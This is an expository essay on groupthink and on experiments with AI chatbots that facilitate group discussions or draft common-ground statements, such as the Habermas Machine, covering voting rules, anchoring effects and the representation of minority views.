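Groupthink is premature agreement in a group whose members hold back doubts or stop looking for alternatives. If seven of the panel's ten members have changed their estimates of lost trade by the end of the meeting, they may have learned something from the others, or they may have given way to avoid an argument. A chatbot facilitator could make groupthink worse by hurrying people towards a consensus. It could also help, for instance by asking for the opinion of the bus driver, who knows that the diversion is too narrow.

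### Janis's account of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made the term "groupthink" famous in a 1972 book about disasters in American foreign policy. One was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba and lost within three days. President Kennedy's advisers were able people, yet they approved a plan with obvious flaws. Janis argued that they wanted unanimity so much that they stopped judging the plan realistically.

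On this account, the main condition for groupthink is a cohesive group, whose members like one another and value belonging. Cohesion does harm when the group is also isolated from outside experts, has a leader who announces a preference early, lacks a routine for comparing options, has members with similar backgrounds, or is under stress from a recent failure or a threat with no good answer in sight.

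Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group cannot fail and take its morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some of them shield the leader from unwelcome information. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, opposed the invasion in writing but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert privately told him to stop pressing the point. Groups with these symptoms consider few options, overlook the risks of the one they prefer, never reconsider those they rejected, and make no plans in case their choice fails.

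The evidence for Janis's theory of groupthink is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Janis knew how his cases had ended when he chose them, and it is easy to find complacency in the minutes of a meeting if you know its decision failed. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that had become available since Janis's work. He argued that the two presidents' political calculations explained the decisions better than a desire for unanimity did. Laboratory studies have not reliably found that close-knit groups make worse decisions. In an early study, published by Matie Flowers in 1977, teams considered fewer solutions when the leader pushed one, but cohesion made no significant difference.

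Robert Baron suggested in 2005 that groupthink needs fewer special conditions than Janis supposed, because people censor themselves and drift towards agreement in all sorts of groups, including ones with no crisis and little cohesion. If he is right, a panel of strangers is also at risk, and experiments on strangers can test parts of groupthink, such as early agreement and silence. We can learn little from them, though, about a president's inner circle.

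### Justified consensus and group polarisation

Ten people may agree because they have good reasons, so researchers cannot identify groupthink from the vote alone. They also need to know whether members had doubts they did not voice and whether the group looked at alternatives. If the panel hears the bus driver's objection, measures the diversion, finds it wide enough and votes unanimously for closure, its agreement is justified. But the same vote is groupthink if the bus driver keeps quiet, even if the diversion turns out to be wide enough.

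Group polarisation is a separate effect, in which people who already lean one way discuss an issue and end up further in that direction. A panel whose average support for closure rises from 7 out of 10 to 8.5 has polarised, even if everybody spoke frankly. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues describe the two usual explanations. In a group that leans towards closure, members hear more arguments for closure than against it, and they also adjust their views to fit what the group seems to approve of. The second process can also produce groupthink, but the first can happen without anyone suppressing doubts.

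### The hidden profile

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task that lets psychologists tell whether a group has agreed too soon. The group can identify the best option only if members share facts that no one else in the group knows.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a version with three members and three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings in areas such as teaching and funding, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see.

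| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared ratings only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What the first member sees | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| What the second member sees | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| What the third member sees | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ratings together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A is the best, but only the first member has any reason to think so. If the members share everything except A's exceptional rating for collaborations, the three candidates tie at three each. The third member knows that decisive rating but starts out favouring C, and so has the least reason to mention it.

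A fact that only one member knows is also less likely to come up simply because fewer people can mention it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has an independent 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. A fact that one member knows then comes up 30 per cent of the time. A fact that three members know goes unmentioned only if all three omit it, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Groups therefore tend to spend their time on what everybody already knows.

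### Three trials with different results

Alsobay's trial used a harder hidden profile. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point added for each favourable fact and one subtracted for each unfavourable fact, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But the researchers distributed the facts so that the runner-up looked best to every member. Some of the 281 groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share information, and others had a facilitator, which was either another participant or GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

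Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, apparently because it drew in people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. In 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, every member added at least one new fact, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help. Neither the reminder nor the human facilitators significantly increased sharing.

The decisions were no better. The best city won in 23 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o and 31 per cent of those without help, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough 95 per cent interval around it runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial was large enough to make a big improvement unlikely. In 254 of the 281 groups, all five members reported the same group decision, and at least 180 of these unanimous groups had chosen a wrong city. (Members reported what the group had decided,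 so some may have disagreed privately.)

Córdova and colleagues got a much better result with GPT-5 as a facilitator in a trial of 138 groups of three. In one condition it sent messages to the whole group, and in another it messaged each member privately. All three members voted for the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6 per cent). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) in each GPT-5 condition.

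Parisi and colleagues ran the charity trial in November 2025, using a task with no right answer. Each of the 293 groups of three held three short discussions, and the researchers measured how closely members' proposed budgets matched before and after. None of the facilitators significantly increased agreement.

| | Alsobay | Córdova and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
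| Starting point | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate | Members mostly close to agreement |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 mini |
| Timing of messages | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When GPT-5 scored a message as likely to help | When the model's instructions called for one |
| Measure of success | Majority reported the best city | All three voted for the best candidate | Closeness of members' budgets |
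| Result | No significant change | Rise from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent | No significant change |

The charity trial's result is the easiest to explain, because a facilitator had almost no room to increase agreement. On the trial's 100-point scale of agreement, the median unaided group scored about 92 before the discussion and 100 after it.

The most important difference between the two hidden profiles is probably what members prefer at the start. Members who discover that they each prefer a different candidate have to compare what they know, while those who all arrive favouring the same city can agree at once, and a few extra facts may not change their minds. Alsobay's results fit this. If the groups had simply counted the facts that came up, 63 per cent of those with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city, hardly more than the 60 per cent of unaided groups. The groups also gave more weight to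 points for the runner-up. Each extra point for the best city multiplied the odds of choosing it over the runner-up by about 1.5, whereas each extra point for the runner-up cut those odds roughly in half.

Córdova's facilitator also had advantages that a town panel's would lack. Its instructions listed which criteria each member had private information about, though not the ratings themselves. It was told to list and count each candidate's exceptional ratings in its summaries, which is the same rule that defined the right answer. Participants knew the rule too, and they earned a bonus if they all voted for the best candidate. Alsobay's participants had a facilitator that kept track of pros and cons, but nobody had told them how much each fact should count. Nobody could give the shopping-street panel's facilitator a list of who knows what, and counting points would not settle whether safety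 matters more than trade.

Timing may have mattered as well. Córdova's system checked the chat every ten seconds for new messages and scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member and a devil's advocate message. It sent the best one only if its score was above 70 and nobody had written in the meantime. Some of Alsobay's participants complained that GPT-4o interrupted and rushed them. Message length is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words and Córdova's instructions set a limit of 75. GPT-5 is also a better model than GPT-4o. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

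### More agreement and more right answers

Córdova and colleagues counted messages in which someone agreed with a proposed choice, such as "I can agree with A too". Both kinds of facilitator raised the number of these messages by nearly 60 per cent, after adjusting for how much each group talked. The groups with facilitators were also right more often, although one would expect groupthink to produce a similar rise in agreement.

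This is partly because a group scored only if all three members voted for the best candidate. A facilitator that just made people agree more often would raise the score, because some of the extra agreement would happen to be correct. Córdova and colleagues do not report how often groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but their odds ratios for unanimous votes imply the figures below.

| Final vote | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
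| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65 per cent of the time without a facilitator, 70 per cent with one that sent private messages and 68 per cent with one that messaged the whole group. If facilitation had increased unanimity but left the accuracy of unanimous groups at 65 per cent, 24 or 25 groups in each facilitated condition would have succeeded, close to the actual 26. Almost all of the gain therefore came with the rise in unanimity.

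The gain still has some value. Facilitation added 14 or 15 unanimous groups per condition, 11 with the right answer and three or four with a wrong one. If those extra groups had picked a candidate at random, only about a third would have been right. Unanimous mistakes rose from 17 per cent of groups to 25 per cent, which chance could easily explain in a trial this size.

The votes of the split groups would help settle the matter. If most of the 23 split groups without a facilitator voted two to one for the best candidate, facilitation mainly brought the third member into agreement. That would be valuable on a jury that must be unanimous, but it would not change the decision of a panel that goes by majority vote.

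With messages to the group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. With private messages the average was 1.9, which was not a significant increase. Córdova and colleagues also found that in 15 of the 26 successful groups with private messages, at most one member had seen enough by the end for the best candidate to come out clearly ahead. One member had seen enough from the start, so the other two had apparently agreed to the right choice without seeing the case for it. They may have trusted a confident colleague or reasoned in some other way, but the success rate is weaker evidence of good deliberation than it first appears.

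### A shift in where the money went

In the charity trial, chatbot facilitators barely changed how much groups agreed, but they did change what groups agreed on. In the trial's second part, 225 groups each discussed one budget without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator. One version of Gemini was told to summarise without suggesting figures. The other was told to step in when it detected one of six problems, such as uneven participation or premature consensus. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less of the budget with the summariser than without a facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the second version.

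Parisi and colleagues think repetition was responsible. Facilitators often restated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones. When a facilitator repeats a figure that somebody mentioned in passing, it may look more official and can become an anchor, a number that pulls later proposals towards it.

One transcript from the trial's first part shows how this might happen. One member had given 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to a charity for orphans. Another had split everything between the two animal charities but offered to change. Gemini repeated both proposals and said that the second could leave the orphans with nothing. The first member then offered to go up to 50 per cent for each animal charity, and Gemini proposed a 50/50/0 split to the group. However, Gemini also asked twice whether anyone wanted to leave something for the orphans. The members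 had strong preferences of their own and might well have reached the same split without Gemini.

There are several reasons for caution about the size and cause of the shifts. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had not chosen the number of groups for it. Each comparison used about 75 groups per condition. The reported result (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for tests of nine charities under two facilitators. But if the test treated group members as independent, it overstated the certainty, because the three members of each group had just agreed on a budget. Gemini also seemed to raise an animal charity's share in the first part of the trial. But that part had no unaided groups, so the comparison used those from the second part and was not randomized.

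Anchoring also doesn't fully explain why the average was lower. If unusual proposals gave the women's fund a large amount as often as a small one, repeating them would make groups differ more from one another without lowering the average. The explanation works only if the proposals that Gemini repeated were mostly low. Researchers could check this by comparing the proposals it repeated with all the proposals made.

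The steering is still plausible enough for a panel to guard against. A facilitator could have this effect even if the council had no preference about the street, so it would not show in the printed instructions. If members wrote down their proposals beforehand, like their estimates of lost trade, the facilitator could list all the figures together instead of repeating the last one mentioned.

### Feeling included

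Participants in the charity trial preferred having a facilitator, and many of those who did said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet the number of messages each person sent was about as uneven as without one, and groups of three sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The summarising version of Gemini wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than the 128 that the three people in the group wrote between them.

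The word "illusion" may be too strong. It is based on the reasons people gave for liking a facilitator, and people who disliked it gave other reasons. When all participants rated how far they felt heard, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. Participants overall did not report feeling more heard with a facilitator, so their ratings do not conflict with the message counts. Message counts are also a narrow measure, because a quiet member whose one objection appears in the summary may have gained more than one who sends three extra messages that everyone ignores.

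The finding shows that a panel cannot tell from members' praise whether its facilitator has evened out participation. The panel would have to count who spoke and check whose points affected the decision. Participation improved in Alsobay's trial, with everyone contributing a fact in more of the groups, but this had no detectable effect on the groups' choices.

### Devil's advocates

Janis recommended assigning someone to argue against the group's preferred option. A human devil's advocate may annoy powerful colleagues, and may argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold. A chatbot has no career to protect, but it too would be arguing for a view it doesn't hold.

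Córdova's facilitator wrote a devil's advocate message when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. Each message named the group's favourite option and argued for another, using only ratings that members had mentioned. These messages reached 56 per cent of participants in the private condition and 76 per cent in the shared one. They evidently did not prevent agreement, which became more common. The same facilitator also summarised and prompted quiet members, so it is unclear from the trial whether the devil's advocate messages contributed to the better decisions.

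A gentler approach is to ask a group whether it really agrees. In the charity trial, the problem-spotting version of Gemini reported premature or unexplained agreement 636 times, more than any other problem, and usually responded by checking whether the group agreed. Nobody verified these reports. Many groups had started with similar views, so Gemini may often have flagged ordinary agreement as groupthink. Participants most often complained that the two facilitators interrupted, wrote long messages and asked questions that missed the point.

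### Support for a junior member who disagrees

A devil's advocate can supply an argument, but it does not make it safer for a real dissenter to speak. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of helping dissenters, in the experiment with 96 Koreans where senior members discounted messages from an AI. Each group had three "seniors", whose instructions led them to prefer a cautious option, and one "junior", whose instructions favored a bolder one. The seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing with them carried a risk for the junior.

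In one condition, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other, the junior could also send it a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected the second condition to protect juniors better, because the seniors could not tell whether an objection came from the junior or from GPT-4o.

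Juniors felt less safe to speak when the chatbot relayed their objections, the opposite of the intended effect. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how safe they felt was 4.25 without the chatbot, 4.08 when it gave its own counterarguments and 3.17 when it relayed their objections. Their average ratings of the whole process, in the same order, were 3.79, 4.92 and 2.92. Some had hoped their view would carry more weight coming from the AI, but the seniors ignored it. Others found it tiring to write to the chatbot while following the discussion, or disliked waiting for its next turn. One said the chatbot had made an idea sound too formal.

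The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, and one said they no longer felt like the only person who disagreed. But this success was limited, because juniors did not report significantly more influence, and across the experiment the final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether following the juniors would have been better. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the chatbot.

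The relay also deceived the seniors, who thought they were reading a machine's opinion when they were sometimes reading a colleague's. A panel that wants to protect dissenters could tell everyone that the facilitator will pass on anonymous objections and label them as coming from members. The seniors might then take the objections more seriously, though in a group of four they would probably guess who had written them.

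### Preparation and missing views

Janis's remedies mostly apply during meetings, but a chatbot can also help before them. In the trial by Li and colleagues, seven minutes with a neutral chatbot that asked questions improved the quality of the later discussion. Participants of all abilities benefited, whereas writing answers without the chatbot seemed to help mainly those who would have contributed well anyway. It also left people with slightly more extreme views than watching an unrelated video did.

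People who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone, and a better understanding of opponents' reasons than either of the other groups. By the end of the discussion, most of these differences had faded, perhaps because the other groups had learned the same things by talking to real opponents.

Opinions also moved closer together during discussions that followed the chatbot. The gap between the two most distant members of a group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 after writing alone and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues tested each of these changes separately, so the differences between them may be due to chance. They also did not measure whether the groups' conclusions were correct. Better arguments and more respect for counterarguments suggest that the convergence was justified, but the trial cannot rule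 out that some people simply became more accommodating.

The chatbot's most serious limitation is that it did not help groups in which nobody held an opposing view, and these are the groups most likely to agree too soon. The groups in Alsobay's study had much the same problem, because all their information pointed to the same wrong city.

Xia and colleagues designed a chatbot for groups like these. It compared the discussion with profiles drawn from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people, picked a type of person whose view was missing, and presented that person's objections with evidence. The researchers tried it on 16 master's students in four groups, who discussed offshore wind power and compulsory energy improvements to homes, such as insulation. Each group also had a session with another chatbot that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Both chatbots ran on DeepSeek-V4.

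With the consensus-seeking chatbot, two of the four groups became more extreme in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members opposed the policy from the start. With the chatbot that introduced missing views, most groups became more moderate. Participants also said that this chatbot brought in more new arguments and made disagreeing somewhat easier, but it did not increase their respect or empathy for people who disagreed. Four groups are too few to establish any of this, and their average starting position differed between the two conditions. The idea is worth testing in a larger trial, which should include a group that hears the missing view from a real person. Janis advised inviting outsiders to challenge the group, which a town panel could do without a chatbot.

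## Majority and minority views in statements and summaries written by AI

Even when a group has heard every objection, an objection can get lost when the group writes its statement. The bus driver on the shopping-street panel might explain that the diversion is too narrow for buses, but the published statement might mention only "some practical concerns". The risk is greater when members never meet and an AI system writes the statement from what each of them has sent in.

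### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known mediator of this kind. Its developers trained two copies of an older language model, Chinchilla, for different jobs. One drafts statements for the group, and the other predicts how much a particular person would like a particular statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how groups of about five people used it:

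1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts a batch of 16 possible group statements.
3. The second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine produces four winners in this way, the members rank them, and the same rule chooses one.
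5. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
6. The first model uses the critiques to write new drafts, which go through the same predicted and real votes. Members then say whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. Members communicate only with the machine, much as two sides in a dispute might talk to a mediator in separate rooms.

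Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. They also accept that the election could serve members unequally, because the second model relies on opinions that averaged 65 words and may misjudge people who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words.

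### The 2024 results

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. The most quoted result comes from 439 of them, in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and the comparison covered only first statements, with no round of critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Longer statements did better, but people still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the machine's and the humans' statements included the minority view.

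Groups were less divided after seeing AI-written group statements. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement, and their groups became no less divided.

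That comparison suggests that the statements brought people together, but it does not show that an AI had to write them. In an unplanned analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so the procedure may matter more than whether a human or an AI writes the statement.

In April and May 2023 the researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion sometimes shifted in the same direction across groups that had no contact with one another. The share who wanted fewer people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. If bias in the AI's statements had caused these shifts, the AI would have been swaying opinion on a large scale. The researchers found no significant link between how far the statements leaned towards a position and how many members moved to it (p = 0.15), but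 the estimate was positive, so a modest effect remains possible.

### What the text says and where people end up

Two of the 2024 findings seem to conflict. The revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share, but members moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

To measure how much weight each side had in a statement, the researchers converted every opinion and statement into a string of 768 numbers and placed each on a line running from agreement to disagreement. They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions would fall at the same point as the statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their weight was exactly proportionate in the first statements, at 0.29, but rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Meanwhile, the original majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

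Both findings can be true because the first describes a text and the second describes people. Suppose seven panel members rate closing a street at 80 out of 100 and three rate it at 20. A statement that gives the three opponents a weight of 0.36 has a position of 0.64 × 80 + 0.36 × 20, or about 58. If everyone moves four-fifths of the way towards it, the supporters drop to about 63 and the opponents rise to about 51. All ten now lean towards closure, even though the statement gave the opponents more weight than their 30% share of the panel. The statement would have fallen below the midpoint of 50 only if it had given the opponents more than half the weight.

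This explains how a majority can grow, but not why average support for the majority's position rose in the experiments. In the example, average support for closure falls slightly, from 62 to 59. Members may have found the majority's reasons better, or they may have conformed once they saw which way the group leaned. Tessler and colleagues point out that groups shown a larger proportion of majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority. That counts against a simple effect of repetition, but conformity is still possible, since a member may need to read only one statement to realise that they are outnumbered.

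The weight of 0.36 also doesn't show whether a statement included a particular objection. A statement could move towards the minority by sounding more hesitant about closure without mentioning the buses.

### Why the voting rule matters

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. Suppose the panel has three drafts. M would close the street permanently, N would keep it open, and B would close it for a six-month trial with set hours for deliveries. Six members rank them M, B, N, and the other four rank them N, B, M.

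M beats both B and N by six votes to four, so it wins even though four members rank it last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, also puts M ahead of B, by 12 points to 10.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a majoritarian rule of this kind is the wrong tool for finding common ground. They would let every coalition of members block some statements, in proportion to its size. The idea comes from work by the economist Hervé Moulin in the early 1980s. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of other statements to it, and the exact condition is

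share of statements they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the members

The inequality is strict, so an exact tie does not block anything. On the panel it works out as follows.

- The four opponents all prefer two of the three drafts, N and B, to M. Two-thirds is more than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so they can block M.
- The six supporters all prefer M and B to N. Two-thirds is more than 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so they can block N.
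- The six prefer only M to B, and one-third is less than 0.4. The four prefer only N to B, and one-third is less than 0.6. Neither group can block B.

Only B survives. The protection has limits, though. If the panel split seven to three, the three opponents could not block M, because they would need to prefer more than 70 per cent of the drafts to it and they prefer only two of the three. The seven could block B, because they need to prefer only more than 30 per cent of the drafts to it, and one of the three is enough. M alone would then survive. With ten varied drafts instead of three, the same three opponents could block the two they liked least, provided they agreed on which those were.

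The result also depends on who supplies the drafts. If the original six-to-four panel received ten drafts, eight of them versions of M, the four opponents could no longer block every version of M, while the six supporters could block B. A council that wanted the street closed could therefore get its way by biasing the drafting model. Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method to avoid this weakness, because identical drafts do not split or multiply the vote. Chooi and colleagues reply that ignoring the number of similar drafts has its own drawback. If a model wrote 99 neutral statements and one that insulted a minority, and members saw the neutral ones as interchangeable, the insult would win under the Schulze method with only a slight majority. Under proportional blocking, any group larger than 1 per cent of the members could stop it if the whole group preferred the other 99.

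A small panel could apply the rule by hand. Ten members would start with 11 drafts, and each in turn would strike out their least favourite of those remaining. Nobody could block the last draft under the condition above. Chooi and colleagues prove that a random sample of people and drafts is enough, however large the population. To be 95 per cent sure, even in the worst case, of a statement within 10 percentage points of meeting the condition, their formula calls for nearly 11,000 drafts.

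Far fewer were enough in their simulations. They had GPT-5 mini play 100 Americans with varied backgrounds, write 100 statements on each topic and rank them all. Each voting rule was applied to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The table shows how far the chosen statement fell short on three divisive topics. A score of 1 means, roughly, that one would have to disregard 1 per cent of the voters in every coalition so that no coalition could block the statement. In the panel example, M would score 6.7.

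| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional veto | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Schulze method | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Most first choices | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 |
| At random | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 |

The proportional veto did best, as expected, because it was designed to meet the standard used for scoring. The Schulze method was clearly worse but still close to the standard, so the reversal in the panel example may be uncommon when there are many varied drafts. Counting only first choices did worse than picking a statement at random. The voters in this test were all simulated, and they may disagree in tidier ways than real people.

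The researchers also asked a GPT model to write its own common-ground statement. Given the 20 statements and every voter's rankings, it scored 0.30 on abortion (lower is better), beating the Schulze method. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives, its statements were much worse and sometimes scored worse than a random choice. Adding descriptions of the voters helped, but its scores were still about ten times those of the proportional veto. A town whose politics differ from the national average should be wary of asking a general-purpose chatbot what its residents have in common.

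Some public platforms, including Polis and Remesh, instead use bridging, which favours statements with support on both sides of a divide. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) compares a statement that 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve with one that 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve. The second counts as more bridging because its lower approval rate is 30 per cent rather than 10 per cent, even though most people in both parties do not support it. Bridging protects the groups that the software has identified, while the proportional veto protects any coalition that agrees on what it dislikes.

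### Minority opinions in summaries

A summary of a public consultation doesn't need anyone's approval, so the organisers can't learn from a vote that it has left people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on writing such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had the models summarise 10 to 300 at a time.

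To judge representation, they asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and then rate a summary, including how well it captured what they thought. They then trained a small model on these ratings to score each summary against each opinion from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose chatbot tested.

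The 18 models got similar overall scores, from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models make poor use of larger inputs. But the score is an average over everyone who contributed an opinion, so a more favourable interpretation is that contributors to a pool of 300 did no worse on average than those in a pool of 100.

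The average can hide lower representation scores among people with unusual opinions. For two of the questions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, representation scores were up to 0.08 lower for those who said yes than for everyone else, depending on the model, which is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models overall. On how AI had changed people's lives, the difference was about 0.02.

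The researchers then ignored what people said about themselves and used software to find opinions unlike the rest. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

The people who felt they were in the minority were mostly not the ones the software picked out. One person who felt in the minority had written only that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which many others had also said. One person the software picked out used AI to help brew kombucha and did not feel unusual. Some of the lower scores for the first group may reflect how the judge handles hesitant writing rather than what the summaries left out. The second group is more worrying for a panel, because a summary that faithfully reported the balance of support could still omit the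 most useful comment. The bus driver, for example, may support closure like most of the others but be the only one who knows about the diversion.

Lazar and Manuali would hold models to a higher standard than the officials who summarise consultations now. Officials are biased too, but their biases differ and may partly cancel out, and the public can hold them to account. One model might summarise every consultation in a country with the same biases. Lazar and Manuali add that any summary helps one side more than the other, so the disadvantaged side will reject it if its accuracy is easy to question.

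### The case against aiming for agreement

Better voting rules and summaries would not satisfy critics who think that agreement is the wrong target. Zaghouani summarises objections that Volpe, Palomo Hernández and Oleart published in 2025. Together they amount to roughly this argument:

1. Deliberation is valuable because people exchange reasons, speak for themselves and reach their own judgement.
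2. A system that optimises for agreement selects whichever text it expects people to endorse.
3. People may endorse a text that passes over a conflict of values, or that represents them in ways they cannot trace or challenge.
4. So the system can succeed at its task while damaging deliberation.

The first premise is close to what most theorists of deliberation believe. Volpe adds that Habermas did not want discussion organised around the goal of consensus. Tessler and colleagues named their machine after his idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions, but expecting agreement to emerge is different from selecting text to produce it. The second premise is accurate for the 2024 system, which its developers designed to maximise approval.

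Most of the dispute is about the third premise, and the participants' own answers give it some support. In 66.6 per cent of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. In 60.3 per cent, they said that their view had not changed. So in at least 27 per cent of rounds, participants preferred the group's wording to their own even though they said their view had not changed. The machine may have written better than they did, or the statements may have been vague enough for everyone to read their own view into them. The outside raters judged the statements informative, which is evidence against vagueness, at least in groups of five.

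Optimising for agreement can damage deliberation, but the argument does not establish that it always does. A panel that had already argued about the street for two days might lose little by asking an AI to draft the wording.

Lazar and Manuali also object to using AI-generated statements to make formal decisions. People with opposing interests have to live with the result, and losers are more likely to accept it if they can see that the procedure was fair. Anyone can check a count of hands, but nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce the steps by which a language model turned ten opinions into one statement, or be certain that no one tampered with it. People who lose to a generated consensus therefore have to take the operator's word for why they lost. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics is short of compromise proposals, and suspect that people in experiments compromise easily because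 they have little to lose.

### Replies from the Habermas Machine's developers

Tessler and colleagues answer some of these points in their 2026 paper. They say that the machine's statements are proposals, which people may criticise, change or reject, and that the system is not meant to make binding policy. They also define common ground more broadly than agreement. It can be a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which then becomes the agenda for a vote or negotiation. They respond to the point about minorities by noting that the voting rule is a separate part that developers can replace. The rules tried in an earlier version of the system ranged from weighting everybody equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member.

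These replies answer the objection about formal decisions fairly well, provided that the panel does hold its own vote on closure afterwards. They are less convincing about influence before the vote. Members using the Habermas Machine vote on four statements and can check that count, but they cannot see the process that has already discarded the other drafts. A statement headed "the view of the panel" may also influence the council, whatever its official status. Revel and Pénigaud, who would treat such statements as a compass that suggests a direction, also warn that people may come to mistake them for the group's actual judgement.

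Tessler and colleagues acknowledge other open problems. Members could misstate their opinions to sway the result, and people who never meet may not build the trust that helps a compromise last. In large groups, a machine designed to win endorsement might also produce short, bland statements. One possible solution is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would combine the 100 statements into ten and then into one. Residents could inspect the text at every stage.

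Working in stages could make things worse for a minority that is spread evenly across the tables. If every table had the panel's split of six to four and used the Schulze method on the same three drafts, all 100 tables would pass M to the next stage. M would then appear to have unanimous support, and the final statement would omit the views of the 400 people who ranked it last. To prevent this, the tables would have to pass on their disagreements as well as their conclusions.

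### Publishing disagreement and contesting the text

Zaghouani proposes that every AI-written statement include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line naming any conflict the group has not resolved. The panel's tension line might read, "Members disagree about whether safer crossings justify a possible loss of trade, and nobody has yet shown that buses can use the diversion."

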